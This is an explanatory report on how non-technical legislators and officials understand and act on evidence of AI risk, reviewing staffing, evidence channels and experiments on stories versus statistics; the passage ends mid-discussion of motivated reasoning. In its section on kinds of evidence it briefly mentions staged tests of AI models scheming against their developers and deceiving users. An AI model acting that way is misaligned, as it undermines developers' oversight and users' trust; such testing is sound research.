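# How non-technical policymakers understand and act on evidence of AI risk

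## Who decides on AI, what do they know about it, and what evidence reaches them?

Most of the people who make public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) have no technical training in it. In this report, a policymaker is any elected or appointed official who makes or votes on public policy, such as a legislator or minister, or a member of that official's staff. Policymakers must judge what AI systems can do and what harm those systems may cause, mostly on evidence that other people bring to them. How they read that evidence and whether they act on it are questions for political science and psychology as much as for computer science. An advocate is anyone who tries to persuade a policymaker, such as a campaign group, company, think tank or scientist.

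A fictional member of the UK Parliament (MP) has four staff, most of whom spend their days on constituents' problems. This week she has a vote on hospital funding, a planning dispute in her constituency, and requests for her opinion on dozens of other subjects. She spends 45 minutes on AI, in a meeting with a campaigner who will ask at the end for her public support. The 45 minutes and the small staff come from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, who held those briefings across the UK's legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025.

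The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026) counts 189 national parliaments with nearly 45,000 members. In the United States, much of the lawmaking happens below the national level. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025. For 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* already counts 1,346 bills in 48 states. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of nearly 270 pages in June 2026 on how to govern "frontier models".

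An AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data how to do things, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and can write text and computer code and answer scientific questions, among many other tasks. Besides answering questions, an AI agent takes actions, for instance on a computer, with limited human oversight. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly these definitions.

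### What policymakers know, and how much help they have

García Martínez judged that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their experience was mostly occasional use of a chatbot for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. This is one campaigner's impression, and she did not test anyone. Her organisation also offers briefings, so it has an interest in finding that people need them. However, she began by seeking out parliamentarians interested in AI, and everyone in her sample had agreed to a meeting, so their colleagues may well know less.

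Nobody seems to have published an independent test of national legislators' AI knowledge in 2025 or 2026. The available evidence is self-reported. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) presents a YouGov poll, now more than three years old, in which only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* gives the sample as just over 100 MPs and reports that between a quarter and a third had no firm view on several uses of AI, answering "don't know" or "neither".

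Zambia's National Assembly went further and sent a questionnaire to all its members and staff. Its technology director told an Inter-Parliamentary Union webinar in April 2026 that the answers showed uneven knowledge and widespread misconceptions. About 59% indicated that they understood the ethical questions and 47% the privacy questions, while 92% wanted continuous training. At the same webinar, a participant from the UK Parliament divided its members and staff into rough thirds: enthusiasts, the curious but unsure, and cynics who regarded AI as hype. This division is also an impression, but the participant was not campaigning on the issue.

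Surveys of how much policymakers use AI are easier to find than surveys of what they know about it, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may still not know how developers train models or what an agent can do unsupervised. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten of the 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed by the advisory firm Penta Group said they used AI at least once a day. The newsletter State of the Art reports a survey in which use among US state legislative staff rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026 used AI in their work, but 38% were undecided on whether government should use more of it. Opinion surveys don't measure knowledge either. *Local US officials' views on the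 impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for example, records the views on regulation and risk of about 500 local elected officials in each of two waves, in 2022 and 2023.

The figures on staffing are firmer. According to García Martínez, an MP has three to five staff, a member of a devolved legislature has two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Very few of these staff can set aside time to study AI. Congress has more help, but less than it once had. In written testimony to a House committee, Noveck (2025) said that committee staff numbers were roughly 40% below their 1980 level and that the in-house expertise of Congress's three support agencies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, or about 150,000 for each of its 535 members. In an earlier survey of senior congressional staff, reported in the Benton Institute's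 *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*, only 6% were "very satisfied" that members had enough time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy.

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him with no direction beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI."

### The kinds of evidence

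What an advocate or an adviser can put in front of such a person falls into six kinds.

- An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its authorised limits, without anyone having staged it. A criminal group that uses an AI system in an attack on a real company supplies one, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminal and state-associated groups do use AI in this way.
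- A staged test is an experiment or demonstration that somebody sets up to see whether an AI system will do something harmful. García Martínez points parliamentarians to experiments by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, on whether models will scheme, meaning that they covertly work against what their developers intended.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. When leading systems reached gold-medal level on the questions of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, that was a result of this kind.
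- A trend line joins such results over time. At the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour; a year earlier the figure was under ten minutes.
- An expert statement offers the judgement of people with standing in the field. The best known dates from 2023, when AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority."
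- A forecast concerns what has not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for AI up to 2030, which run from stagnation to a sharp acceleration, along with expert forecasts of particular capabilities.

Psychologists and political scientists divide evidence more coarsely, into case evidence and statistical evidence, and most experiments on persuasion use this division. Case evidence describes one event or person in detail. Statistical evidence summarises many observations as a number, rate or curve. Policymakers usually hear about incidents as cases, while benchmark scores and trend lines are statistical. A staged test can be either, depending on who presents it. The transcript of one run in which a model deceived its user is a case, and the share of a thousand runs in which it did so is a statistic. Expert statements and forecasts don't fit either category well. A forecast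 may contain a percentage, but the percentage expresses somebody's judgement about the future, and the listener has to decide how far to trust the forecaster.

Advocates also argue from analogy. García Martínez points out that engineers must show a bridge can carry several times its expected load before anyone drives over it, and asks why AI developers should face a lower standard. The analogy can help an MP who already accepts that AI is dangerous decide how to treat it, but it provides no evidence about how any AI system behaves.

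The six kinds of evidence are not equally available for every risk. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. For risks that may come with more capable systems, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A policymaker can therefore hear about victims of fraud, but will mostly hear about experiments and opinions when asking whether humans might lose control of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, suggests that they ask anyone with a proposal what evidence it rests on and what evidence would change that person's mind. It adds the harder question of whether evidence that would change the person's mind will arrive in time to act on it.

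### The channels

Evidence comes to policymakers by several routes, and the route affects what they see.

Committee hearings are the public channel for evidence. A committee invites witnesses, who submit written statements and answer questions. The choice of witnesses matters a good deal. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, they included the heads of OpenAI, the chip company AMD and the computing firm CoreWeave, and the president of Microsoft. Staff usually draft the questions, and some now use a chatbot to help, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

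Private briefings and lobbying are harder to observe. Transformer says company-sponsored briefings fill the gap left by a lack of in-house expertise. It reports that in the previous year Meta spent $26 million on US lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, though Meta and Google lobby on much besides AI. Several UK parliamentarians and staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear from an organisation concerned with the risks. Think tanks also brief policymakers. Hammond's think tank runs a fellowship for mid-career staff and helps sponsor dinners and trips to San Francisco where senior policymakers hear from AI companies.

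Legislative research services exist to give members information from a source with no interests of its own to promote. Congress had one devoted to technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports under a board of 12 legislators balanced between the parties. A team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done part of that work since 2019 and has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called it "better than nothing" in the publication Transformer. Germany kept its equivalent office, which gave parliament a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared.

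More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, but it makes no policy recommendations, so legislators who want to know what to do must look elsewhere, often to a state committee. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) identified AI study committees in 31 US states and analysed the 18 state reports then available. These reports consistently stressed benefits over risks, and their discussions of risks tended to be brief and unspecific. A state legislator who relies on such a report gets a less detailed account of the risks than the research literature provides.

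News coverage is another source of evidence for politicians, and a sign that voters may care about the issue. García Martínez brings recent articles to her meetings and finds that parliamentarians often ask to keep them.

Written comments are the easiest route for researchers to trace when studying how evidence reaches policymakers. Before US federal agencies turn broad statutes into detailed rules, they must invite and consider public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related requests from ten agencies and extracted the sources each one cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. But the data cover only citations in public documents, and companies that can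 brief officials in person have less need to cite sources in writing. Tran and colleagues also cite work by Furnas and others on policy in general rather than AI, which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two US parties drew on largely separate scientific literatures. Only 5% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both.

AI is policymakers' newest source of evidence. In the Penta survey, 27% of federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Axios describes the 27% as level with experts and web searches. The topics they use it for will sometimes include AI.

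### From attention to action

Evidence that reaches a policymaker may still have no effect. It helps to divide uptake, meaning what evidence does to a policymaker, into five steps.

1. Attention: the policymaker gives the evidence some time, by taking the meeting or opening the report.
2. Understanding: she could restate correctly what the evidence shows.
3. Belief: she changes her mind about what is true, or how likely it is.
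4. Public position: she says so on the record, in a speech or with a signature.
5. Official action: she uses the powers of her office, for example to introduce a bill, cast a vote, fund an agency or issue a rule.

Researchers can rarely observe all five steps, so they measure one. A count of opened emails measures attention, a quiz measures understanding, and a questionnaire before and after a briefing measures belief. Researchers can infer little about the next step from any of these, because each step has a different obstacle. Lack of time keeps policymakers from paying attention, and jargon keeps them from understanding. They can also remain unconvinced for reasons unrelated to the evidence. One parliamentarian listened to García Martínez and her colleagues explain the risks, then replied that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous. One in three of the lawmakers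 she met later supported ControlAI's campaign publicly, but a lawmaker can sign in a minute without anyone else's consent, whereas passing a law requires a majority.

Policymakers also do not always take the steps in order. A legislator can vote for an AI bill because her party leaders told her to, without having read anything about AI, and someone who studied only votes would count her as persuaded.

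The last gap is between noticing evidence and acting on it, and the figures that show it cover US rulemaking as a whole, not AI in particular. In a study summarised by Tran and colleagues, Love examined where agencies cited public comments in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of those places, the agency changed nothing in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, which Love attributes to the fact that a record of having answered comments makes a rule easier to defend in court.

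## Do stories move politicians more than figures?

Experiments can separate the early steps of uptake, because a researcher can randomly assign people to see different evidence and compare what they open, believe or remember. Many experiments compare case evidence with statistical evidence, but few recruit politicians, who are much harder to reach than the public. *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025) reports three experiments, none about AI, on elected officials in Chile. Cruz, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, invited about 2,700 officials, from municipal councillors to senators, to take an online survey containing all three, and about 300 gave usable answers. He registered his predictions beforehand, so he could not adjust them to fit the results.

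### One patient against a complaint rate

In the experiment with the clearest result, each politician read one of two short texts about Jorge, who had just been treated at the local public hospital, and then rated the hospital from 1 to 10. In the first, Jorge said that the staff had treated him badly and that he would never go back, but the hospital reported that only about 1% of its users complained. In the second, Jorge was grateful and said he would always return, but about 20% of users complained. The hospital's average rating was 4.3 among politicians who read the first text and 6.8 among those who read the second, even though the complaint rate in the second was about 20 times as high.

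Psychologists call this error base rate neglect. A base rate is how common something is in a whole group, and people neglect it when they judge the group from a single case. Here, the base rate is the share of patients who complain. If the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and 1% complain, it gets 100 complaints, and Jorge's may well be one of them. His story includes details about his visit that a percentage cannot, but it is very weak evidence about the other 9,999 patients.

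Cruz attributes experienced politicians' mistake to the vividness of stories, an explanation he takes from the psychologists Nisbett and Ross. Readers can picture Jorge and feel annoyed on his behalf, which they can't do with a percentage. This is plausible, but Cruz did not measure what the politicians in his study felt.

The result is also easy to overstate. Cruz writes in his abstract that politicians "consistently ignore statistical information", and his design cannot show that. He changed the story and the figure together, so only their combined effect is visible. Let S be the number of points a politician adds when Jorge's experience changes from bad to good, and F the number of points she adds when the complaint rate falls from 20% to 1%. If the two effects simply add up, the gap between the groups is the first minus the second:

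S − F = 6.8 − 4.3 = 2.5

The story's effect would be 2.5 points if politicians ignored the figure, and 4.5 points if the figure had an effect of 2 points. Both cases would produce the same gap, so the experiment shows that the story outweighed the figure by 2.5 points, but not how much weight the figure had. Cruz acknowledges this in his discussion of limitations, where he claims only that a story has more influence than a figure when the two conflict.

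Four groups, one for each combination of story and complaint rate, would have separated S from F, but he bundled the two because each group would have contained fewer than 70 politicians. He also argues that varying only the story, with the complaint rate fixed, would have shown what a story adds but not whether it has more effect than a figure.

The outcome must also depend on which story and which figure a researcher picks. Jorge's reactions are extreme, while the higher complaint rate, 20%, is less so. Cruz notes that about 17% of patients in Chile's municipal health services are dissatisfied, so a councillor who knows the local clinics might regard 20% as ordinary. The 1% rate is harder to dismiss, but it comes from the hospital itself, and a politician might reasonably doubt a hospital that reports almost no complaints. If an independent audit had found a complaint rate of 60%, Jorge's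 gratitude might have counted for much less.

Jorge's story always came before the figure. Cruz cites research which suggests that order matters little in texts this short, but he could not check that here. A more serious limit is that 93% of the politicians in his survey held local office. The effect looked similar for national politicians, but the survey included only about 20 of them, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Everyone also answered straight away, without the colleagues, advisers and delays that surround a real decision, so Cruz thinks the experiment may overestimate the effect.

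Cruz gave the same hospital texts to 1,325 Chilean citizens. Politicians and citizens rated the hospital about equally after the good story. After the bad one, politicians gave it 4.3, citizens 4.8 and citizens with higher education 5.0. Cruz had not planned this comparison, and the gap between politicians and citizens as a whole could be chance, so the results don't show that politicians are worse at this than their voters. But more than 90% of the politicians had a degree, and neither their education nor their experience in office seems to have protected them from the story's influence. The comparison also gives some support for applying the results of experiments on the public to politicians. So does an earlier meta-analysis by Kertzer, which Cruz cites to support the view that political elites and the public mostly respond alike to the same treatment.

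### Getting a legislator to look

A story or figure can change people's minds only if they read it. In a headline experiment, Cruz asked politicians which of two newspaper articles they would choose, one on wildfires or one on drought. Half saw a wildfire headline quoting a victim who had lost everything and a drought headline describing areas that depended on water trucks. The other half saw a drought headline quoting residents who sometimes had to choose between flushing the toilet and watering their animals, and a wildfire headline giving the share of victims who reported losing everything, about 40%.

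Most politicians in both groups chose to read about drought, 86% in one and 79% in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. They preferred drought whatever the headline looked like, so its form could have little effect on their choice. Cruz had chosen the two subjects to be similar, but he suggests that drought may have looked more like a problem on which the politicians had to act, for instance by sending more trucks.

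*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on attention, this one about AI. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random, along with an invitation to a webinar for state legislators. The messages contained a narrative, expert information with fact sheets, or, for the control group, background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each message also had one of two frames, emphasizing either economic and geopolitical competition or AI's social and ethical effects.

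In an article for a general audience, Schiff and Schiff give examples of the narratives. One was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Only the Williams story resembles Jorge's. The story about competition has characters and a plot but no victim a reader could picture, so the experiment tests narrative in a broad sense, not only stories about one person.

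An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, narratives raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. This surprised them because AI is a technical subject and governments had been setting up task forces and fellowships to gain more expertise in it.

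Both percentages are relative increases, so an advocate would need the control group's engagement rate to know whether a 34% increase is large or tiny in practice. Two invented rates illustrate this, assuming each kind of content went to a third of the offices, about 2,430. If 5% of the control group had engaged, that would be about 122 offices, compared with 156 for expert information and 163 for narratives. If only 1% had engaged, the numbers would be 24, 31 and 33. At either rate, choosing a narrative over expert information would gain seven offices or fewer out of 2,430.

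Legislators, whatever their party, engaged as much with emails framed around ethics as with those framed around economic competition. State legislatures range from ones that meet for only a month a year to ones with many full-time staff, and Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in the better-resourced ones engaged much more, as did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI. That result may no longer hold, because in late 2021 ChatGPT did not exist and an email about AI policy was a novelty. In 2026, 48 states have had AI bills before them, and their legislators presumably receive a lot more email on the subject.

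Clicks also measure only attention. A staff member who opened the story of Robert Williams may not have changed their view of facial recognition or mentioned the story to the legislator.

Public health researchers have asked policymakers whether they would use what they had read. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, 331 local policymakers each read one of four versions of a policy brief on obesity: the usual kind, one that told a story, one that emphasised risk, and one that did both. No version scored significantly higher than the others, and 42% of readers said they were likely to use the brief. A trial by Brownson and colleagues gave a similar result. Policymakers rated their likely use of data-driven and story-driven briefs almost identically, at 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, according to the systematic review *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and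 health system managers*. Another review, *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, adds that opinions on which style was useful varied with the policymaker's position, so the similar averages may hide different preferences.

People can't reliably report what influences them, so policymakers' answers in the obesity trial don't establish that relevance matters more than style. In that trial, 92% said local data were important in deciding what to work on, and those who said so were far more likely to expect to use the brief. But Cruz cites work by Olsen in which people said they preferred statistics and were still affected more by stories. A policymaker who sincerely says she relies on local data may still be influenced by Jorge's story.

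### What remains the next day

A legislator may vote months after a briefing, so it matters what she still remembers by then. Cruz tested memory by giving half the politicians in his study a text about Juan, who had a bad experience with Chile's tax service, and the other half the percentage of the service's users who complained. After some unrelated questions, he asked them to write down what they remembered. Two coders, who did not know which text each politician had seen, scored the answers 0 for nothing relevant, 1 for a vague memory and 2 for a specific one. The average was 0.79 for the story and 0.59 for the figure. Each group saw only one kind of evidence, so this comparison is cleaner than the hospital comparison.

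But both scores are low, and the average politician remembered less than a vague outline of either text, even within a single survey. One respondent, whose answer scored 0, wrote "Was it about a fire?", perhaps because the survey also contained headlines about wildfires.

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) found that, among members of the public, the effect of a statistic on beliefs faded by 73% in a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32%.

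A working paper of the same title by Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) describes the procedure in more detail. They recruited 985 participants online for their main experiment. Each participant guessed how likely a randomly chosen review of each of three made-up products was to be positive. Without further information, the sensible guess was 50%. For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a single review with an account of the experience behind it, such as Justin being served stale fish by a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. For the third, they learned nothing more. They stated their guesses immediately and again a day later, without seeing the information again. Accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $30.

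| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift still present after a day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Participants who recalled the kind of information and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

At first the statistic had slightly more effect than the story. People evidently do use a figure when they see it by itself and have money at stake. By the next day most of them had forgotten the statistic, and only 7% could still state it exactly.

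Vividness explains at most part of this gap. Among participants who read reviews with neutral descriptions, which presumably stirred less feeling than Justin's dinner, 49% still recalled the information correctly. Graeber and colleagues attribute most of the gap to interference, in which similar memories make it harder to recall the right one. Percentages are easier to confuse with one another than a story about stale fish is with anything else. The gap widened as they raised the number of products from one to three to six, as we would expect if interference were the cause.

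They also found a partial remedy. Asking participants to imagine a typical review while reading the statistic did not increase its effect on the first day, but more of the effect lasted to the second. The imagined review added no information and only gave people a distinctive cue for recalling the number. Among participants who correctly remembered what they had seen, stories and statistics kept their influence about equally well, so figures seem to lose influence because people fail to recall them, not because people recall them and discount them.

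Nobody has run this experiment with legislators and AI, and a day is short compared with the time legislatures take to act. If interference works the same way there, an MP who hears five benchmark scores in one meeting will remember each one less well than if they had heard only one, because the scores are so similar.

### Frightening subjects and discouraging stories

Studies outside politics have often compared anecdotes with statistics, with mixed results. To find out why, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*. They concluded that anecdotes persuade more when people are emotionally engaged, for example because a threat is severe, the issue concerns health or they are personally affected, and that statistics persuade more when engagement is low. People may also lean on anecdotes when they feel anxious and vulnerable, according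 to *UTA study* (Booth, 2020), a press release from the university of two of the researchers.

Jorge's hospital fits this pattern because it was a health issue. AI is harder to place because politicians disagree about how severe the threat is. An MP who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe sees a severe threat, so by this account a story should affect her more than a figure. A colleague who thinks AI is hype sees no threat, and the meta-analysis suggests that a figure would work better on him, though advocates may be inclined to bring him their most dramatic story. This extrapolates from studies of persuasion in general, and it relies on differences between studies, which are weaker evidence than differences between randomly assigned groups.

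The direction of a story also matters. BR-UK's *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support* describes an experiment in which researchers at Edinburgh and University College London asked more than 300 UK citizens about six unpopular policies, including a tax on meat and seafood, lower urban speed limits and limits on household energy use. Participants rated each policy's likely effectiveness and whether they supported it. They then saw a plain explanation, a statistic, an anecdote, or a statistic and an anecdote together, and rated the policy again.

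Neither statistics nor anecdotes in favour of a policy changed these ratings. An anecdote against the policy reduced both belief in its effectiveness and support for it, but the drops were smaller when a favourable statistic was added. *Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support*, a preprint on three online experiments with 901 people in the UK, has the same finding in its title, but it resembles the BR-UK work so closely that it may not be independent confirmation.

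One example makes it unclear whether the researchers measured only the effect of personal stories. The anecdote against energy limits contained the argument that they would fail because people on high incomes would pay their way out. This is as much an objection to the policy as a story, so a reader could find it convincing without being swayed by anyone's personal experience. Many participants gave reasons of this sort, such as fairness and personal freedom, when they explained their ratings.

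Still, the finding should worry anyone who wants to use incidents to win support for AI regulation. The anecdotes in this experiment were bad news about a policy, so they resemble a small company's claim that a proposed law would put it out of business more than a story about a person harmed by an AI system. If the result carries over, a story like the company's could help opponents of an AI bill more than a story of the law working well could help its supporters.

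### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from whether people saw a story and a figure together. The politicians in Cruz's study saw both, and the two contradicted each other. The Schiffs sent each office only one or the other, as the health researchers did with most of their briefs. Recipients therefore couldn't favor a story over a figure they had also seen, and the two performed about equally. Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement, since a story that does no better than a figure at first can be well ahead a day later.

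The BR-UK experiment also bears on the question that Cruz's design left open. If a favourable statistic softens a hostile anecdote, people who see both give the statistic some weight. In the hospital example, F was therefore probably more than zero, so the story was worth more than 2.5 points. This assumes that Chilean politicians weigh evidence roughly as British citizens do, but that is a better guess than assuming they ignored the number.

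Policymakers who deal with AI rarely receive only one kind of evidence. A minister may read a shocking report about one chatbot user in the same week that an official tells her such cases are rare. Cruz's result suggests that the report will influence her more than the official's statement. A harm that has not happened yet has no case to report, so a trend pointing towards it may have little effect on her, even if it deserves more attention than the chatbot case.

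Stories could also change whom a minister blames. Cruz cites research by Iyengar in which people who heard about individual cases tended to hold individuals responsible instead of society or government. He did not test this on the politicians he studied, but if it holds for them, a minister who hears about one victim might blame the user or the company concerned and see less need for a law. Cruz also notes that better-off and better-connected citizens are more likely to contact politicians, so the stories politicians hear tend to come from them. *Anecdotes or Statistics?*, by Bardhi and Bobkova, presents a model in which an anecdote can be an advocate's better choice even when the audience is rational.

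Invented stories can depict harms that have no victims yet. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), members of the public used an AI system to help them write about their own lives in a future where a policy risk had come true. Writing about satellite cybersecurity changed their policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) more than reading an expert's story did. For science funding, the difference was only 0.16, and the exercise's effect could not be distinguished from that of writing about something unrelated. The exercise made distant risks feel closer on both subjects but gave participants no evidence of how likely those risks were, so a policymaker moved by writing such a story would have no better grounds for concern than before.

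There appears to be no published experiment comparing how policymakers respond to an AI trend line with how they respond to an AI incident, though a small or recent one could exist. The hospital experiment is an imperfect substitute. A complaint rate describes the present and takes a second to read, while readers of a trend line have to extend the curve and then work out what harm might follow. The question being answered can also differ. The politicians who sided with Jorge made a mistake because the question was how good the hospital was for its patients in general. But a single well-documented case can settle whether an AI system can do something at all, so a legislator who gives it more weight than an average when answering that question is not making a mistake.

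## Can politicians judge figures, and do figures change their minds?

Even without a competing story, a figure can fail to inform a politician. She may not be able to tell whether it is reliable, or she may resist it because it contradicts her existing beliefs. Political scientists and economists have tested officials for both problems, but never with figures about AI.

### Telling good evidence from bad

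*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians recognised some weaknesses, treating evidence as less informative if it came from a sample chosen for convenience, if the estimate was imprecise, or if it showed correlation but not causation. But a majority still treated unreliable evidence as informative, and the more professionalised politicians were no better at judging it than the rest. When the reported effect was large, poor evidence persuaded them as much as good evidence did.

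*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) measured how much each feature of a study counts with policymakers. In a conjoint experiment in November 2025, the researchers showed 1,713 US local policymakers pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, and asked which, if either, they would recommend. A table described each pair under 15 headings, such as cost and method of evaluation, and the researchers filled in the entries at random. Because of this, the average difference in recommendations between programmes with large effects and those with none must come from the size of the effect.

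| Change in a programme's description | Change in its chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | +8.9 |
| Lower instead of higher cost | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 (could be chance) |

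The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where a large effect was equally persuasive whether it came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. Only the experiment can establish that a programme works, since a focus group is a discussion among a few people. Participants also rated studies with large effects as more trustworthy, by a third of a standard deviation, even when the studies were otherwise identical. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

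The tables' length, 15 rows, probably made little difference, since people in pilot studies chose in much the same way from tables with fewer than ten rows as from tables with more than 20. The sample is a bigger problem. Only 0.7% of the employees on the mailing list responded, and just 2.5% of the respondents, about 43 people, held elected office. Most of the others were lower-level managers or frontline staff, some of whom may have little to do with policy. But the experiments on mayors and councillors, who do hold office, also found that large effects persuade regardless of quality.

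Participants were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. For example, if a scheme cuts evictions from 4% of tenants to 2%, the fall can be described as two percentage points or as 50%, and 50% sounds far more impressive.

Other studies suggest that officials care about sample size. *How Research Affects Policy* found that Brazilian mayors valued larger studies more. In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) asked US state and local education officials to choose between studies of charter schools. They also preferred larger studies, as well as studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and weaker designs. Nakajima deliberately hid the studies' findings, whereas Spohn and colleagues showed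 them. Officials may pay attention to a study's size until they see a striking result, and then pay attention mostly to the result.

### Good news and uncertain estimates

A careful reader also asks how uncertain a figure is. A study might find that a programme raised school enrolment by 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 3 to 7, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. She should find the estimate less persuasive if the interval is wider.

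Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this on 400 people, whom they recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, in this case government officials such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the others were researchers or worked for aid agencies. Each participant spread probabilities over the possible effects of an imaginary programme on enrolment, saw results from two imaginary studies, and then spread the probabilities again. The two answers reveal k, the weight the person gave to the new evidence:

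new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

An official who expected 3 points, saw evidence of 5 and moved to 4 has moved halfway to the evidence, so her k is 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the k she should have used. If B is the variance of her belief (a measure of how uncertain it is) and E is the variance of the evidence, then k = B / (B + E). This makes k one half when the two variances are equal, and one fifth when the evidence has four times the variance of her belief.

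Participants gave more weight to results that exceeded their expectations than to results that fell short by the same amount. When Vivalt and Coville left out only the most extreme answers, k was 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. When they left out more of the extreme answers, the difference was 0.08, which could be chance. Participants also seemed to reduce k too little when the interval was wide, but only one of the three main tests gave a clear result.

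Uncertainty did affect their choices in another part of the survey, where 308 participants helped to divide a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to that option. The difference between people who saw higher and lower estimates of the effect was slightly smaller, at 7.1 points.

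The policymakers started out more optimistic about the programmes than the researchers did, and surer of their estimates, although they knew less about the subject. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled new evidence, but the sample included so few policymakers that Vivalt and Coville could easily have missed a modest difference.

Officials can learn some of these skills. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) randomly assigned 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the UK to a two-hour course on either using evidence or citizens' assemblies. The politicians signed up without knowing which course they would get, so a difference in enthusiasm can't explain the results. The evidence course improved their statistical literacy and increased their willingness to pay for evidence, although political constraints still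 affected how they used it. Pereira and Zelizer registered the trial in July 2026, about 18 months after it ended, so the registration doesn't show which outcomes they had planned to measure.

### When the figures contradict a politician's views

Statistical training may not help a politician who does not want to reach the conclusion the figures support. Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes or wants. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, looked for it among 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of the country's total. They first asked the councillors whether the public or the private sector was better at providing public services, a question Danish politicians argue about constantly. Later in the survey, some councillors saw this table about two fictitious schools and had to choose the better school.

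| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The public school has more satisfied parents only because it has more parents. There, 107 of 139 parents (77%) are satisfied, compared with 47 of 56 (84%) at the private school, so the private school is the right answer. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, or with the schools named only A and B. A parallel experiment asked about road maintenance.

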